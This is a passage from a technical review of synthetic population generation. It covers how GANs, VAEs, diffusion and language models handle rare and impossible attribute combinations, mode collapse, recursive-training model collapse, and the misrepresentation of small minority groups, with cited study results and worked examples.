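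The minus sign means that training increases the ratio, and the cap $\tau$ ends the reward once the outputs differ enough. Latent diversity regularization (LDR) does something similar for close neighbours, by adding a small change $\delta$ to one input:

$$\mathcal L_{LDR}=-\mathbb E\big[\lVert G(z+\delta)-G(z)\rVert\big]$$

The cross-latent agreement penalty (CLAP) compares the outputs of two independent inputs, however far apart the inputs are:

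$$\mathcal L_{CLAP}=\mathbb E\big[\exp(-\lVert G(z_1)-G(z_2)\rVert)\big]$$

This penalty is 1 for two identical people and falls quickly as they become more different, so it acts mainly on near-duplicates.

None of the three terms contains information about which attribute combinations are possible. Only the GAN's critic penalizes impossible combinations, and it was trained only on the 1% sample.

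| Generator | Combinations produced | Feasibility | Diversity | Count-aware diversity | Novelty | Count-aware novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 6,351 | 0.898 | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.600 | 0.479 |
| With CLAP | 5,412 | 0.935 | 0.678 | 0.684 | 0.637 | 0.548 |
| With IGP | 6,408 | 0.919 | 0.741 | 0.684 | 0.706 | 0.579 |
| With LDR | 5,460 | 0.934 | 0.714 | 0.690 | 0.676 | 0.545 |

The plain GAN recovered 60% of the unseen combinations, and IGP raised this to 70.6%. When the scoring accounts for frequency, these figures fall to 48% and 58%, so the generators found many of the missing kinds of people but produced too few of them. Feasibility also rose with every penalty, which Abbasi and colleagues take as a sign that the generator explored more effectively. The same team's earlier paper, *Enhancing Diversity and Feasibility* (Abbasi, Patterson and Farooq, 2026), applied IGP to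 census and travel data together and raised recall by 10% and precision by 1%.

The effect on the population as a whole was much smaller. Count-aware diversity rose from 0.666 to at most 0.690, so at least 31% of the synthetic people would still have to change cells to match the survey, compared with 33% for the plain GAN. The study doesn't report this score for the training sample copied 100 times, so it is unclear whether any generator came closer to the survey than copying did. The table also gives only one result per variant and no measure of variation between training runs, so the ranking of the three penalties is uncertain.

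### Real people who count as infeasible

In this study, a combination is feasible if it occurs in the survey, which covers about 4% of the region's population. A combination shared by ten residents has a 66% chance of being absent from a random 4% sample, and one shared by 25 residents has a 36% chance. A second real survey of the same size would therefore probably score below 100% on feasibility too.

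With IGP, about half of the combinations that the GAN produced, roughly 3,200, do not occur in the survey. They account for only 8% of the synthetic people, or about four people per combination. Some must be structural zeros, which are impossible combinations such as a child with a driving licence, and others probably describe rare residents whom the survey missed. The feasibility score treats them all as errors, so it can't be used to count the structural zeros.

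The reference data also explain much of the difference from the Danish results. The GAN with IGP produced about 1.3 supposedly structural zeros for each sampling zero it recovered, compared with 20 to 140 in the Danish results. It had far fewer possible combinations to choose from than the Danish GAN with seven attributes. Its output was also checked against 100 times as many people as it was trained on, whereas the Danish check used fewer people than the training did.

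### Four kinds of generator on Korean data

Three studies used the same Korean travel surveys, which makes their methods easier to compare. Kim and Bansal (2022), in *A Deep Generative Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis*, combined the surveys of 2010, 2016 and 2021 into a population of 1,066,319 people with 13 attributes. A 5% sample contained 30,837 of the population's 264,005 attribute combinations, and 56.4% of the population had one of those 30,837. They measured recall as the share of real people whose combination appears at least once in the synthetic data. Recall gives common combinations more weight than the Montreal study's diversity measure does, but it doesn't measure how many synthetic people have each combination.

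Their main idea was that sampling zeros should lie closer to the sample than structural zeros do. If $\hat x_j$ is one of $M$ synthetic people and $x_i$ one of $N$ people in the sample, the boundary penalty is the average distance from a synthetic person to the nearest real one:

$$R_{BD}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\min_i\lVert\hat x_j-x_i\rVert$$

A second term, $R_{AD}=-\frac{1}{NM}\sum_j\sum_i\lVert\hat x_j-x_i\rVert$, rewards distance from the sample as a whole, to make the model more likely to generate unusual people. Combinations from the plain models supported the idea, as the sampling zeros tended to be closer to the sample. But when every category has its own 0-or-1 entry, the distance depends only on how many attributes differ. Changing a 40-year-old driver's age to 45 moves the record as far as changing it to five. Kim and Bansal therefore also measured distance in a space learned by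 a neural network, where similar numbers represent related categories.

Two studies from 2025 tried newer generators on the same data. *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* used a diffusion model without any added penalty. *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* further trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the sample written as sentences. One version listed the attributes in random order, and the other used an order set by a Bayesian network. The study also prompted GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, to generate more people from a few sample records.

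| Generator | Combinations produced | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample, copied | 30,837 | 56.4% | 100% |
| Bayesian network | 303,723 | 78.4% | 73.7% |
| Plain VAE | 355,277 | 81.0% | 71.8% |
| VAE with boundary penalty | 265,875 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| Plain Wasserstein GAN | 279,336 | 80.2% | 79.7% |
| GAN with boundary penalty | 155,586 | 74.7% | 89.0% |
| GAN with average-distance term | 273,622 | 81.2% | 80.4% |
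| Diffusion model | 288,862 | 83.8% | 81.1% |
| GPT-2, random order | 180,504 | 80.3% | 90.8% |
| GPT-2, Bayesian-network order | 120,541 | 76.0% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o with examples | 40,666 | 50.2% | 84.6% |

Kim and Bansal's abstract makes their results sound weaker than they are. It describes the VAE with the boundary penalty as generating "23.5% of the population ignored by the sample", and gives 18.3% for the GAN. These figures are each model's recall minus the sample's 56.4%, so they are percentages of the whole population. The sample missed 43.6% of people, of whom the VAE recovered at least 54% and the GAN at least 42%.

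The boundary penalty mostly traded recall for precision, raising the GAN's precision by 9.3 points and lowering its recall by 5.5. It also increased the errors for single attributes and pairs. The average-distance term improved both scores by a point or less. That may be chance, because when the language-model study retrained the plain GAN and VAE, they scored nearly two points higher on precision than Kim and Bansal's.

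The diffusion model had the highest recall, and its precision was slightly above the plain GAN's. It also had the lowest error for pairs of attributes among the trained generators in that comparison, at 0.034 compared with 0.048 for the best GAN. The diffusion model used default settings, but the study copied the GAN and VAE results from Kim and Bansal instead of rerunning those models.

The GPT-2 models had the highest precision. The study attributes this to their earlier training on ordinary text, which taught them which attributes go together. That is plausible, but the study didn't test the same network without that training, and versions with four and nine times as many parameters did no better. Part of the gain may come from producing fewer unusual people, which two settings control directly. One is the temperature $T$. The probability of each possible next piece of text is proportional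 to $e^{s/T}$, where $s$ is the model's score for that piece. A low temperature favours typical people, which raises precision and lowers recall. More passes through the training data have the same effect.

The GPT-2 models reproduced the population's proportions much less accurately. With the Bayesian-network order, the single-attribute error was 0.249, compared with 0.032 for the retrained GAN, a difference that precision and recall barely reflect. GPT-4o covered even less of the population than the sample did, so a few examples were not enough for it to reproduce the population's variety. Generating a million people with it also cost about $1,075, whereas the GPT-2 model ran on a personal computer.

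Wrong proportions matter less if planners use the synthetic people only as a starting pool. *The Fragility Of Synthetic Populations Over Time* uses a Bayesian network and a diffusion model to generate far more people than the target population needs, then selects from them. Iterative proportional fitting can also adjust the pool to match known totals, but it can increase the number of people with impossible combinations of attributes as easily as the number with rare ones.

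The doubt about what counts as infeasible applies to the Korean data too. The full data has 20 times as many people as the 5% sample and almost nine times as many combinations. A larger survey would therefore contain many more combinations, including those of some people now counted as infeasible.

### Forbidding impossible combinations

Learned penalties make impossible people rarer but can't rule them out, as Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge. The second stage of the Montreal study, which gives each synthetic person a day's trips, shows this with a simple rule. Anyone recorded as travelling that day should have at least one trip, and anyone recorded as not travelling should have none. The real data has no exceptions, but between 321 and 2,813 of the 162,588 synthetic people broke the rule, depending on the models used.

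A modeller who knows such a rule can enforce it most simply by deleting every record that breaks it, but this changes the proportions of groups in the remaining records. Suppose 20% of people are children, 60% are adults with a driving licence and 20% are adults without one. A generator that draws age and licence independently produces children with licences in 12% of its records, and deleting those records leaves too few children.

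| | Population | Independent draws | After deletion | Fitted with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child, licence | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Child, no licence | 20% | 8% | 9% | 20% |
| Adult, licence | 60% | 48% | 55% | 60% |
| Adult, no licence | 20% | 32% | 36% | 20% |

The last column comes from including the rule when fitting the model. If the generator draws 50% children and 75% licence holders independently, deleting the impossible 37.5% leaves exactly the right proportions. *Multiple Imputation and Synthetic Data Generation with the R package NPBayesImputeCat* (2020) describes a program that finds such values. The user lists the impossible combinations, and the program repeatedly simulates the impossible people the unrestricted model would have produced and refits the model to the real and simulated people together. In the example, it would add about 60 simulated children with licences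 to every 100 real people. *Multiple Imputation of Missing Values in Household Data with Structural Zeros* (Akande, Reiter and Barrientos, 2017) gives impossible households zero probability in a model of the same general type, which sorts households and their members into hidden classes.

Neural generators can enforce rules too. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024) adds a layer just before the output to make the values satisfy a set of linear inequalities. For example, if a licence is coded as 1 or 0, the inequality age ≥ 16 × licence prevents anyone under 16 from having one. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) notes that the layer works with any deep generative model and can be active during training, so the rest of the network can adapt to it. Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, extended the method to rules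 with alternatives, such as requiring a commute time to be either zero or at least five minutes. Their layer removed every violation, even for generators whose output had often broken the rules, and improved the F1 scores of classifiers trained on the data by up to 21.4%.

For combinations that are certainly impossible, explicit rules are clearly better than penalties, and the two can be used together. But the rules are hard to write. *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* warns that listing all the impossible combinations may not be feasible for data with many attributes. Broad categories also make rules harder to write, since an age band of 15 to 19 includes people who are old enough to drive and people who are not.

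Abbasi and colleagues prefer penalties partly because strict constraints could exclude rare but valid people. This objection applies only to rules against unlikely combinations, because a rule against impossible ones excludes no real people. But it is easy to mistake an unlikely combination for an impossible one. The Montreal study gives a young person in full retirement as an example of a structural zero, but a few such people exist, and a rule against them would permanently remove them from the synthetic population.

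## How generators lose parts of the population

Generators can also fail to produce kinds of people who were in the training sample. This failure, called mode collapse, is common in GANs. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) defines it as a case where an event has a positive probability in the real data but a probability of about zero under the generator. In tables, this usually means that a rare category disappears.

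### What a missing group costs

Some loss functions hardly penalise a generator for leaving out a whole group. Suppose 90% of a population is type A and 10% is type B. Let $p_j$ be the population's share of each type and $q_j$ the generator's. The forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

and the reverse KL divergence swaps $p$ and $q$. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares both distributions with their average, $m=(p+q)/2$:

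$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

The table gives all three for some faulty generators, in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Generator's output | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% A | infinite | 0.105 | 0.036 |
| 81% A, 9% B, 10% impossible people | 0.105 | infinite | 0.036 |
| 90% A, 10% impossible people | infinite | infinite | 0.069 |

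Forward KL is infinite whenever the generator gives no probability to someone who exists. Fitting a Bayesian network or a language model by maximising the probability of the real records minimises forward KL, and VAEs and diffusion models minimise related quantities. Training therefore penalises these models heavily for leaving out a group in their training sample and much less for producing people who don't exist, so they are more likely to make the second error.

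The original GAN loss approximates the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence between the real and generated distributions, and equals $2\,\mathrm{JS}-\log 4$ when the discriminator is perfect. JS can be as high as $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, but a generator that omits a tenth of the population and otherwise matches it has a JS of only about 5% of that maximum. The increase in JS from omitting a group is roughly proportional to the group's size. For a group that makes up 0.1% of the population, it is about 0.00035, which is easily lost in the noise of training.

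The last row shows how this can lead to collapse. A generator that produces impossible people in place of type B has a JS divergence of 0.069. It can almost halve that by producing only type A.

### Following the discriminator

A GAN generator's loss matches the Jensen-Shannon divergence only if the discriminator is optimal, but in practice the two networks take turns learning. While the discriminator is fixed, the generator does best by producing only the kind of record that the discriminator currently scores highest.

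Suppose 90% of the population is type A and 10% is type B, but the generator makes only type A. A perfect discriminator would then give a type A record a 0.9/1.9 = 47% chance of being real, and a type B record a 100% chance. If the generator switches entirely to type B, the discriminator adjusts and gives type B a 0.1/1.1 = 9% chance and type A a 100% chance. This pushes the generator back to type A, so one type is missing whenever training stops.

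The generator may also never find type B, because it learns only from the scores its own records receive. *Imperfect ImaGANation* (Jain, Olmo and colleagues, 2020) explains that the random inputs that would produce records of a minority group rarely come up, so the discriminator rarely scores such records and the generator gets little feedback on them.

### Missing faces

Jain and colleagues trained GANs on 17,245 photographs of engineering professors at US universities. Online workers classified 50 of the real photographs and 150 faces generated by each GAN. They judged 24% of the real faces to be non-white, compared with 1.33% of the faces from DCGAN, a simple and popular model, and 11.33% of those from the more advanced ProGAN. The share of faces with mostly feminine features fell from 20% to 6.67% with DCGAN but did not collapse with ProGAN. Fifty photographs give only a rough estimate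 of the real shares, but DCGAN's losses are too large to be due to chance.

Face models typically make classes that are rare in the data even rarer in the output, according to *Fairness in generative modeling* (Zameshina, Teytaud and colleagues, 2022). Balanced training data doesn't always prevent uneven output. In *On the Fairness of Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2021), five generators trained on equal-sized groups of house-number images produced groups of unequal size.

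### High precision, low coverage

In tabular data about people, mode collapse typically shows up as high precision with low coverage, because the records look realistic but lack variety. *TabSCM* (Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) measured alpha-precision and beta-recall for a range of generators. The table lists precision first and coverage second. TabDiff, TabDDPM and TabSyn are diffusion models.

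| Generator | Adult census data | Home-equity borrowers | Diabetes patients | Loan applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | 0.78 / 0.27 | 0.96 / 0.11 | 0.89 / 0.09 | 0.87 / 0.06 |
| TabDDPM | 0.96 / 0.49 | 0.92 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.06 | 0.45 / 0.03 |
| TabSyn | 0.99 / 0.48 | 0.98 / 0.49 | 0.98 / 0.23 | 0.95 / 0.10 |
| TabDiff | 0.98 / 0.55 | 0.97 / 0.44 | 0.97 / 0.23 | 0.99 / 0.07 |

CTGAN's synthetic borrowers are a clear example of this loss, with a precision of 0.96 but a coverage of 0.11. On the census data, the diffusion models had about twice CTGAN's coverage and higher precision. Their coverage scores of around 0.5 are probably better than they look, because the usual program for beta-recall counts a real person as covered only if the nearest synthetic person is at least as close as the nearest other real person. Perfect synthetic data would score about 0.5 on this test if the real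 and synthetic files were the same size.

The diffusion model TabDiff, however, had a precision of 0.99 on the loan data but a coverage of only 0.07. Every generator in the study, including those that model causes explicitly, had a coverage of 0.12 or less on this data, so the low coverage may be due to the measure or the dataset (one attribute has 317 categories) rather than mode collapse.

A simpler test is whether a minority keeps its share. *JANUS* (2026) checks this on three datasets in which the smaller class makes up between 12% and 24% of records. The score is 1 minus the relative error in that share. CTGAN averaged 0.742, meaning its minority share was off by about a quarter, and TVAE averaged 0.844. The score doesn't distinguish between shares that are too high and too low, so it can't show how much of the error is due to collapse.

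### How far the remedies work

The Wasserstein loss replaces the JS divergence with the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by the distance it has to travel. For the generator that makes only type A, this is 0.1 times the distance between the types. The critic's scores change gradually from one type to the other, so they can push the generator towards type B even when it produces no type B people. But missing a group with a 0.1% share adds only a hundredth as much to the loss as missing one with a 10% share at the same distance.

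Another remedy is to judge records in packs. *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) gives the discriminator several records at once, either all real or all synthetic. In the example, 65% of packs of ten real people contain someone of type B, while no synthetic pack does. Packing makes a missing group stand out more than a group of the wrong size. For single records, a generator that makes 20% type B and one that makes none are both at a total variation distance of 0.10 from the population. For packs of ten, the distance is 0.36 for the first generator and 0.65 for the second.

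Lin and colleagues tested packing on images made of three handwritten digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. DCGAN produced an average of 99 combinations in an earlier study and 79 in their own runs. With packs of two, it produced all 1,000 in every run. They also tried a Wasserstein GAN with smaller networks. The Wasserstein loss did not prevent collapse by itself, since this model produced 314 combinations without packing, compared with 928 with packs of two and 966 with packs of four.

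Packing worked less well when the discriminator was small. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, training on packs of four recovered only 667 of the 1,000 combinations. Lin and colleagues note that an ordinary GAN can learn all 1,000 if its discriminator is large enough. The test is easier than real population data in one respect, because the combinations are equally common and consist of the same ten digits. A small group of people with its own pattern of attributes is harder to learn. If the group makes up 0.1% of the population, only about 1% of packs of ten real people will include a member.

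CTGAN adds balanced sampling to both of these methods. During training, it requests each value of an attribute with a probability proportional to the logarithm of the value's count. If 9,990 people in a file speak the majority language and 10 speak another, CTGAN requests the second language about 20% of the time instead of 0.1%. The generator must then produce speakers of that language, and the critic compares them with real ones. This balances only one attribute at a time, so it doesn't help with a rare combination of common values. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* also warns that when categories are extremely unbalanced, even a generator told which category to produce may revert to the majority values. CTGAN's low coverage in the table shows that the three methods together are not enough.

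Other methods change how the generator is trained. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes unrolled GANs, which let the generator anticipate the discriminator's next updates instead of responding only to its current scores. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, unrolled GANs recovered fewer combinations than packing did. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* proposes freezing some layers of a trained generator and retraining the rest to restore missing categories. This is a sensible repair, but someone must first notice which categories are missing.

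Diffusion training removes the cause more directly. There is no discriminator to follow, and the network has to repair every real record in the training sample, so type B contributes about 10% of the examples whatever the generator currently produces. *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (2026) compared the two approaches on photographs of pets, with only 20 training images for each of the rarest breeds. The GAN's images of these breeds formed two or three tight clusters away from the real images, while a fine-tuned diffusion model's images broadly overlapped with the real ones. The GAN's problem was less pronounced with 50 images per breed. But the diffusion model had already learned from a huge collection of other images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

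### Narrowing at sampling time

A generator that has learned the right distribution can still lose groups when someone draws records from it, because several common settings, such as a low temperature in a language model, favour typical output. If the model chose directly between types A and B, a temperature of $T$ would make each type's probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$:

| Temperature | Type A | Type B |
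|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 99.93% | 0.07% |

A language model applies the temperature to each piece of text rather than to whole people, so the effect depends on how the model writes the record. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, found that biographies generated at low temperatures had a much less varied vocabulary than human-written ones. Variety was close to the human level at a temperature of 0.9, but at 1.2 the text became less like human writing.

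Guidance has a similar effect in image diffusion models, which use it to make the output fit a request $c$ more closely. It aims roughly at the distribution

$$q(x\mid c)\propto p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^w$$

where $w=1$ gives the proportions the model has learned, and larger values favour people who are more typical of the request. Suppose the model has learned that women are half the population and 20% of engineers. A randomly chosen man is then four times as likely to be an engineer as a randomly chosen woman. With $w=3$, the ratio of men to women among the generated engineers rises from 4 to 64, so only 1.5% of them are women.

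GANs can be sampled with a setting called truncation, which moves the generator's internal inputs towards their average to give cleaner images. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022) found that, without truncation, the face generator StyleGAN2-ADA largely preserved the racial make-up of its training photographs. Stronger truncation made the existing imbalance worse, so the loss in this case came from sampling rather than training.

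Filtering for quality can also reduce a group's share of the data. If a filter accepts 90% of type A records but only 50% of type B, the share of type B falls from 10% to 5.8%. Such a difference is likely when the generator has seen few examples of a group and produces it less well. Jain and colleagues found that both of their GANs produced lower-quality faces for non-white people than for white people, so a filter would probably have removed a larger share of the non-white faces.

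### Training on synthetic output

A generator trained on another generator's output loses further parts of the population. The Swedish comparison by Qin and colleagues, for example, trained generators on records from a synthetic population, so any group missing from that population would also be missing from the training data.

Even a generator that fits its training data perfectly loses small groups this way. Suppose each generator copies the exact proportions of its 1,000 training records, then produces 1,000 new records to train the next one. Once a group is missing from one set of records, the next generator gives it zero probability, so it cannot return. The table gives the approximate chance that a group has vanished after repeated rounds.

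| Original share | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 1% | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |

The average share over many such chains stays at 0.1%, because the group grows in some of the chains where it survives. An evaluator who looked only at the average would see no error.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process model collapse. In its early stage, models lose the rare cases. In its late stage, the output has little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. The paper shows that a chain like the one above must eventually produce only one kind of record, and that each kind's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original data. It also proves that if each generation fits a normal distribution to a fixed number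 of values drawn from the previous generation, the variance eventually shrinks to zero.

Chance alone can take a long time to remove larger groups. With 1,000 records per round, it would take about 650 rounds on average for only one type, A or B, to remain. But other errors add up much faster. Shumailov and colleagues identify errors from models that are too simple for the data and from imperfect training methods. Narrow sampling is another source. Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 in every round would reduce type B from 10% to 2.4% after five rounds and 0.2% after ten.

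They also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, by repeatedly fine-tuning it on text written by its previous version. By the ninth generation, it responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance declined clearly when they kept none of the original text, but only slightly when each round included a random 10% of it. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so that choice may have caused part of the narrowing.

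### Keeping the real data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that such experiments mostly replace the old data in each round, whereas in practice new data usually accumulates alongside it. They trained chains of language models on children's stories, diffusion models on molecules and VAEs on faces. Replacing the data made every kind of model worse, but when they kept all the earlier data, including the original, the language models did not get worse and the diffusion models stayed about the same.

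For chains of linear regressions, they prove that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round replaces the data, but has a fixed upper limit if the data accumulates. The same reasoning applies to a group's share of a population. If each generator copies the proportions of all the data so far and adds the same number of new records, the error variance added in round $i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$. The total can never exceed

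$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64$$

times the variance in the original sample. The standard error therefore grows by at most 28%, compared with more than 200% after ten rounds of replacement. A group in the original sample also can't vanish from the accumulated data.

More data alone is not enough. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models on equally large datasets made up entirely of the latest model's output, the models still got worse, though more slowly. A limit on the average error also doesn't protect every group, which matters to anyone who needs the small groups in a population. The VAEs trained on accumulated data still produced both men and women, but the faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses and accessories. The VAEs' error also kept rising slowly.

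Later work mostly agrees that some real data is essential but differs on how much is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable if synthetic data replaces all real data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. That may be true for the distribution as a whole, but 1% real data does little to bring back rare groups. If 10 of the 1,000 training records in each round are newly sampled real people, a vanished group that makes up 0.1% of the population has only about a 1% chance of reappearing in that round. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that models stay stable only if the share of real data is high enough.

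*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that synthetic data can stop a model from improving even at 0.1% of the training data. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, because an error can stay below a fixed limit and still stop falling. The disagreement is partly about how to define collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than it would with the same amount of real data, which is a stricter standard than a bounded error.

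Keeping real data also requires knowing which data is real. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that existing remedies assume developers control the training loop, know which generator produced the data or have reliable labels. A statistical office that keeps its original survey can easily tell which data is real, but someone who collects survey answers or biographies from the web often cannot.

### Effects on group differences

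Repeated training can also change how models treat the groups that remain. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained chains of image generators together with classifiers that learned from the generated images. Each classifier took its labels from the previous one, so it learned that classifier's mistakes as ground truth. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the minoritised gender group's share fell to 0% within ten generations. On FairFace, which is balanced by race and gender, the images deteriorated badly but the groups kept their shares. The outcome therefore depends on the data and is hard to predict. Replacing half of the synthetic data with real data slowed the decline considerably.

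Wyllie and colleagues also tested a remedy that fills each training batch with equal numbers from every combination of group and label, as far as the available records allow. It usually made the classifiers fairer, but it can't add people whom the generator doesn't produce. In one FairFace experiment, the first generator made too few non-white faces, and balancing the batches did not help. In chains of classifiers, each one looked almost 100% accurate and perfectly fair when judged against the previous one's labels, so the decline in accuracy and fairness was visible only in comparisons with the original data.

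A generator can avoid losing parts of the population if its output resembles its training data closely enough. Taori and Hashimoto found in *Data Feedback Loops* that how much bias grows depends largely on whether the model's outputs behave like samples from the training distribution. The outputs of a model that always gives the most likely answer don't. If 80% of nurses in the data are women, it will describe every nurse as a woman, and a model trained on its output will learn that there are no male nurses.

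Proskurina and colleagues looked for such changes in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained it on 27,752 real biographies covering 28 professions equally, then for five more rounds on biographies it had generated. Each synthetic biography began with the first 30 tokens (short pieces of text) of a real one. They measured how well the model recognised people's professions from real biographies, and averaged the squared differences between the results for men and women. This gap rose from 13.18 to 15.84 after one round and to 19.38 after five. For instance, the model became better at recognising female nurses than male ones, and male professors than female ones.

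The gap widened before other damage was visible. After the first round, the model's score on a general knowledge test had barely changed, from 42.14% to 41.97%, but by the fifth round it had dropped to 32.08%. The gap changed less regularly when the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples. It rose to 18.82 after two rounds but fell back to 13.45 after five, by which time the model had become clearly worse at recognising professions in general.

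Proskurina and colleagues also report that perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, improved from 16.07 to 10.55 in the version with real openings. But they calculated it on each round's training text, which was synthetic after the start. Text that has lost its unusual cases is easier to predict, so the improvement may be a sign of collapse.

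## Why small and minority groups come out worst

Synthetic data can include a small group and still misrepresent it. The data may contain too few of the group's members, give them the wrong traits, or get the traits right but the relations between them wrong. Suppose a minority has 100 members, of whom 60 have a degree, 50 have a high income and 45 have both. The table compares this group with three faulty copies.

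| | Members | With a degree | With a high income | High income among graduates | High income among non-graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real group | 100 | 60 | 50 | 75% | 12.5% |
| Too few members | 40 | 24 | 20 | 75% | 12.5% |
| Wrong traits | 100 | 20 | 25 | 75% | 12.5% |
| Wrong relations | 100 | 60 | 50 | 50% | 50% |

Counting the group's members reveals only the missing people, and an analyst can correct for those by giving each of the remaining 40 a weight of 2.5. An analyst can find the wrong traits by comparing the group's own marginals with the reference, but finding the wrong relations requires comparing pairs of attributes within the group. Overall scores hardly change because the group is so small. In a population of 10,000, the copy with the wrong relations has 30 people in the wrong cell, a total variation distance of only 0.003.

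### What 20 people can reveal

A survey of 2,000 people includes about 20 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. If half the group has some trait, the standard error of the estimated rate is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/20}$, or 11 percentage points. For a trait equally common among the other 1,980 people, it is 1.1 points. The survey's estimate for the small group could easily be 35% or 65% instead of 50%, and a generator fitted to the survey would start from that error. Relations between traits are even harder to estimate, because just four yes-or-no traits spread the 20 people over 16 possible combinations. A group that makes up 0.1% of the population has two members in the survey on average, and the chance that it has none is $0.999^{2000}$, or 13.5%.

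A random survey would need about 200,000 people to estimate the 1% group's rate as precisely as the majority's. Deliberately recruiting more of the group is much cheaper. Interviewing 400 members would cut the standard error to 2.5 percentage points, though the generator would then have to use the survey weights.

### The pull towards the majority

A generator that estimated every group separately would reproduce the accidents of those 20 interviews. Most generators therefore share information between groups. The simplest way to do this is to average the rate among the sampled members, $\bar y$, with the majority's rate, $m$:

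$$\hat p=w\,\bar y+(1-w)\,m$$

If $d$ is the true difference between the two groups and $v$ is the sampling variance of $\bar y$, the expected squared error is $w^2v+(1-w)^2d^2$, which is smallest at $w=d^2/(d^2+v)$. Suppose the true rate is 50% in the small group and 30% in the majority. With 20 members in the small group, the best weight is 0.76, and the estimate averages 45%. With 1,000 members, the best weight is 0.99, and the estimate averages 49.9%.

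This averaging reduces the typical error for the small group from 11.2 points to 9.8, so a good model should do some of it. But it moves every trait toward the majority, so the group as a whole looks more like the majority than it really is. Totty and Watson found that synthesis tended to shrink group differences in census data, which fits this pattern.

Real generators don't calculate the best weight, and they often move a small group's rate closer to the majority's than that weight would. If a decision tree needs at least 50 people in each leaf, the 20 members must share a leaf with at least 30 other people. If those 30 have the majority's rate, the synthetic members get a rate of 38% instead of 50%.

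A Bayesian network may ignore the group. Under the score $\log L-\tfrac{k}{2}\log n$, the program adds a link from group to trait only if the link raises the log-probability of the 2,000 records by more than 3.8. Giving the 20 members their own rate raises it by only about 1.7, so the program leaves the link out. Unless another attribute captures the difference, both groups then get a rate of about 30%. The sample would need about 45 members of the group for the program to add the link.

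### Groups that scatter into small cells

Small numbers can also be a problem inside a large group. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people are each described by three attributes with ten categories each, and each possible combination of categories is a cell. In the uniform group, each attribute determines the other two, so everyone falls into ten cells of about 100. In the varied group, the attributes are independent, so the 1,000 people are spread over 1,000 possible cells. If an agency protected privacy by deleting everyone in a cell of fewer than five people, it would keep the whole uniform group and lose about 98% of the varied one.

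Sen, Task and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse Community Data for Benchmarking Data Privacy Algorithms*, call this subpopulation dispersal. They measure how well the existing attributes $F$ predict a new attribute $X$ with the uncertainty coefficient

$$U(X\mid F)=\frac{H(X)-H(X\mid F)}{H(X)}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. If $U=1$, adding the attribute creates no new occupied cells. If $U=0$, it multiplies their number by the number of categories in $X$, provided the population is large enough. In between, they prove upper and lower bounds on the increase, both of which rise as the new attribute becomes more independent of the others.

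Their paper presents the Collaborative Research Cycle, a programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that collects synthetic and otherwise anonymised versions of the same extracts from the American Community Survey. The national extract has 27,254 people from 20 areas chosen for their diversity. For versions with ten demographic attributes, Sen and colleagues scored how closely the data matched the original for each of the four largest groups by race and sex. They compared tables of four attributes, with 1,000 as a perfect match. The more dispersed groups usually scored worse. The table gives the overall score, the gap between the groups' scores, and the share of unique people in the original whose records reappear unchanged.

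| Version | Overall score | Gap between groups | Unique people reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% of the records | 887 | 75 | 5% |
| Random 40% of the records | 967 | 23 | 40% |
| Decision trees (synthpop), one run | 968 | 25 | 25% |
| Decision trees (synthpop), another run | 952 | 78 | 37% |
| Bayesian network | 901 | 12 | 23% |
| TVAE | 799 | 64 | 9% |

Every person has the same chance of being in the random 5% sample, but it still has a gap of 75, so having fewer records is enough to hurt some groups more than others. Settings also matter, because the two decision-tree runs have similar overall scores but very different gaps.

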